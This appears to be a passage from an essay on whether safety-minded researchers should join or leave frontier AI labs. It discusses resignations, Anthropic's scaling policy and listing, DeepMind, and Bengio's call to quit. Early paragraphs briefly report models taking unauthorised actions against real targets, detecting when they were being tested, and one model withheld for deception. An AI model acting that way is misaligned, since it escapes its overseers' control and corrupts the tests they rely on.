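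Coxon got important new evidence after he joined. Models from both companies took unauthorised actions against real targets that summer, and he told Axios that models' ability to detect when they were being tested had become a daily fact of the work. He could therefore have been right both to join in May and to leave in September. But his main objection was foreseeable, so his decision to join looks less careful than Carlsmith's.

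Coxon also told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors. He worried that it would, because a company under pressure to race has to cut corners. According to Fortune (2026), Ian Krietzberg, a journalist at Puck, complained that Coxon had revealed no specific wrongdoing and was "not blowing the whistle" on either company. That is true, but the criticism applies more to those who treated the resignation as an exposé than to Coxon, who was making an argument about the race.

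Robinson criticised OpenAI more directly. He had worked there for three and a half years, helped to draft the Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 model launches. The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'* summarises his essay for The Atlantic, in which he objected to "iterative deployment", OpenAI's practice of releasing a system and strengthening its safeguards when problems appear. He wanted AI companies to work more like nuclear power stations. Mint's *'No place to grow artificial minds'* quotes him blaming a culture of "unimpeded optimism" about solving problems as they arise.

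OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation* reports that OpenAI held back a model on 28 September, days before the essay appeared, when it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had done badly on alignment tests and was more deceptive. The article also says that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for breaking its rules on sensitive information. As with Aschenbrenner's dismissal in 2024, outsiders can't tell whether those dismissals were fair.

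Robinson's complaint is only partly about drift. Critics of Hilton's post objected to this approach in 2022, so a recruit in 2023 could have known about the objection. By 2026, however, a failure could do more damage. Robinson's decision to stay through 2024 is fairly easy to defend, because only an insider could write those reports, and they gave the public information it would not otherwise have had. But they may also have made hurried launches look more careful than they were.

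### Has Anthropic drifted?

Critics who hold this view often begin with the Responsible Scaling Policy, the rules Anthropic adopted in 2023 to match stronger models with stronger safeguards. Carlsmith's essay covers two of their complaints. One is that Anthropic trained models at the policy's third level of risk without first defining the "warning sign evaluations" it had promised. The other is that Anthropic narrowed its security standard for that level so that it no longer covered theft by employees who already had access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

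Carlsmith thought both choices might have been reasonable. But he also thought they showed the weakness of any voluntary policy, since a company can amend it, even by the proper procedure, just when competition makes it inconvenient.

A third complaint is that Anthropic now pushes the frontier of AI capabilities. Carlsmith found some evidence that early investors believed it had committed not to. He noted that it had once held back to its own disadvantage, so its reluctance had probably been genuine, and he distinguished abandoning a sincere intention from breaking a promise. That distinction matters for judging Anthropic's honesty, but it would not have helped a recruit who joined because she expected restraint.

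Anthropic's stock-market listing of 19 November 2026 raised about $81 billion, the most of any company in history, according to AP. Public shareholders seem likely to increase the pressure to make money, as investors did at OpenAI. Anthropic tried to limit this pressure, according to Fortune's account of the filing. A trust whose members may not directly hold the company's stock elects most of the board, and the founders jointly control just over half the votes on almost everything else. Public shareholders therefore can't vote through faster releases on their own.

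These arrangements are stronger than a statement of good intentions. But OpenAI's nonprofit board also looked strong on paper until November 2023, and no comparable public conflict has tested Anthropic's trust. Even without a vote, managers can face commercial pressure from a falling share price or from employees whose savings are in the company's stock.

Eleven days after the listing, however, Dario Amodei announced several steps to slow the development and release of Anthropic's models in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Anthropic had put off training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. It had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse were better. It would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

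Anthropic's training delay is better evidence than a promise, because the company gave up time that its competitors could use. However, Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The estimate may be so low partly because smaller-scale research continued during the delay. Anyone who counts the delay in Anthropic's favour should also give OpenAI credit for cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra.

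The two sides are partly talking about different things. A company can weaken a written rule one year and postpone a training run in another, but the postponement does not restore the rule. There is fairly good evidence that Anthropic has moved away from some earlier commitments, or at least from what people reasonably understood them to be. The evidence that it now gives safety much less weight is weaker. Coxon said he had not seen that happen, but his view was limited to four months in a non-safety job.

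The answer also depends on when the employee joined. Someone who joined in 2021 to work at a lab that held back from the frontier has seen a large change. Someone who joined in the spring of 2026 knew that the lab competed at the frontier, and Nolan reports that it filed confidentially to go public that June.

### Google DeepMind

When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, Hassabis sold on the condition that Google would not allow the company's technology to be used for purposes such as autonomous weapons, according to *Demis Hassabis on the new coming age*. DeepMind's leaders later spent years negotiating for a more independent legal structure, but Google ended the talks in 2021, the Wall Street Journal reported that May. In February 2025, Google dropped its public pledge not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance.

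Safety researchers who joined after May 2021 could have known that Google had the final say, and those who joined after February 2025 could also have known that it was willing to withdraw an ethical commitment. Autonomous weapons are a different danger from losing control of AI, but the withdrawal was still useful evidence of how firmly Google would hold to its other principles.

Turner was already on the staff and tried to change the company's course. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, he describes collecting about 250 colleagues' signatures in a day or two on a petition against a military deal that lacked limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. He then sent Hassabis a 25-page proposal with alternative contract terms. Senior managers insisted that Google would not sign such a deal, and he left when it did. By his account, he had used an insider's influence for about two months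 and had clear proof that it was not enough, so both his staying and his leaving look sound.

Hassabis has since moved from running the lab to chairing it, and has become chief scientist of Google's parent company, Alphabet. Google's *The next chapter of our AI momentum* presents the change as letting him concentrate on the future of AGI, and says he will keep advising the lab's teams. Still, his move shows that a leader can leave his post while researchers who joined because they trusted him are still at the lab.

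DeepMind has been hiring fewer people for each one who leaves, though most are not leaving in protest. Fortune (2026) cites data from the company Zeki showing that DeepMind hired about 12 researchers and advanced engineers for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but only about two in the third quarter of 2026. A quarter of those who left in the past year went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Most of them therefore joined a competitor, which is hard to read as a rejection of the AI race.

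Anthropic's ratio of hires to departures in 2025 was 22 to 1, against 5.7 to 1 at OpenAI. This ratio doesn't measure how content staff were, since a company of 1,000 people that loses 100 of them in a year and hires 2,200 has the same ratio as one that loses 10 and hires 220.

### Bengio's call to leave

On 8 October 2026 Yoshua Bengio, one of the scientists who developed deep learning, asked safety-minded researchers to quit. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio (2026) wrote that safety work at the labs was not doing enough to slow a dangerous race, partly because it sometimes conflicted with their main goal of releasing the next model. He rejected the labs' argument that each must reach self-improving AI before a less responsible rival or China does. He thought none of them was ready to build it safely.

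He did not condemn the people who stay. "There are real reasons to continue", he wrote, above all that employees have far more information and resources than the public. He also admitted that for years he had played down colleagues' warnings because he could not face the idea that his life's work might do harm. Someone who finds good reasons to keep a job she loves should take that account seriously, although it doesn't show that her reasons are wrong.

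Bengio has an interest in the matter. Last year he founded LawZero, a nonprofit that aims to build AI that is safe by design, and he told his readers it needed people like them. But LawZero's funding also strengthens his argument. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to its work, so a researcher who left a lab in late 2026 had a better-funded alternative than one who left in 2024.

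Some senior safety researchers at Anthropic had explained their position a month earlier, in response to Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, wrote that Coxon was right and put his own estimate of the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. He also wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks wrote that more senior employees tended to be more worried, and that the labs keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

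These replies shocked the writer Cal Newport more than the resignation did, and he titled his response *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. The size of the danger does not by itself settle where someone should work, though it does seem strange to believe the danger is so great and still go to work at Anthropic. If the risk of catastrophe is 10%, and a researcher could lower it by 0.01 percentage points inside Anthropic or by 0.005 points outside, she should stay. If the two reductions were swapped, she should leave. Both answers would be the same if the total risk were 2% or 30%.

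Newport's reaction makes more sense as an objection to the company than to Hubinger's choice of job. Carlsmith, who works there, agrees that no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone. A calculation of what one researcher can prevent will not satisfy people who think it is wrong to take any part in imposing that risk.

Benton described the dilemma his former colleagues felt. If they stop, less conscientious people may replace them, and if they continue, they may take part in enormous harm. The fear of being replaced is a weaker objection to Bengio's argument, because he was addressing the whole group. If a few dozen of a lab's most respected researchers stopped at once, the lab could not easily replace them, and governments would notice.

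Those who stay can also act together. In July more than 1,300 employees of frontier labs signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing AI development. Fortune (2026) called its wording careful and slightly vague, but the request is more persuasive because it came from employees of the companies it would restrain.

Independence makes it easier to criticise a company or a government, but people outside the labs also choose which disputes to join, so leaving a lab does not guarantee that someone will speak out. In February, Turner asked Bengio for a public statement supporting Anthropic, which was refusing the Pentagon's demand to remove limits on the use of its models. By Turner's account, Bengio's office declined and gave no reason.

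Coxon told Time that many of his colleagues had accepted the race as inevitable and tried only to make their own work as safe as possible. Bengio quoted this as an example of what he wanted to change. This attitude is a poor reason to stay, because people who hold it have already given up on the influence that is supposed to justify working inside a lab. Hubinger and Marks at least tried to use that influence when they replied publicly.

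### Verdicts that are premature

It is too early to say how far Anthropic has drifted since it went public less than three weeks ago. The first useful evidence will come in January, when the delayed training run is due to begin. If Anthropic can then name the security and alignment improvements it made, and outsiders can confirm them, the delay will be stronger evidence that it has not drifted. The pause on general releases will be a harder test if competitors launch stronger models while it lasts.

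Outsiders also can't yet judge the decisions by Hubinger, Marks and others to stay. Those decisions depend on arguments inside Anthropic that may not become public for years, as happened at OpenAI.

Benton and Engels gave clear reasons for preferring METR, and those reasons were good given the evidence they had. Three months is too soon to know whether they will achieve more there. That will depend partly on how much access the labs give METR, and the labs could withdraw it.

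Carlsmith has not explained how his choice compares with the other work he could have done. He could do so at any time, so his case does not need to wait for results. Sharma could settle most of the speculation about his departure by saying what the pressures were and whether Anthropic's managers were responsible for them.
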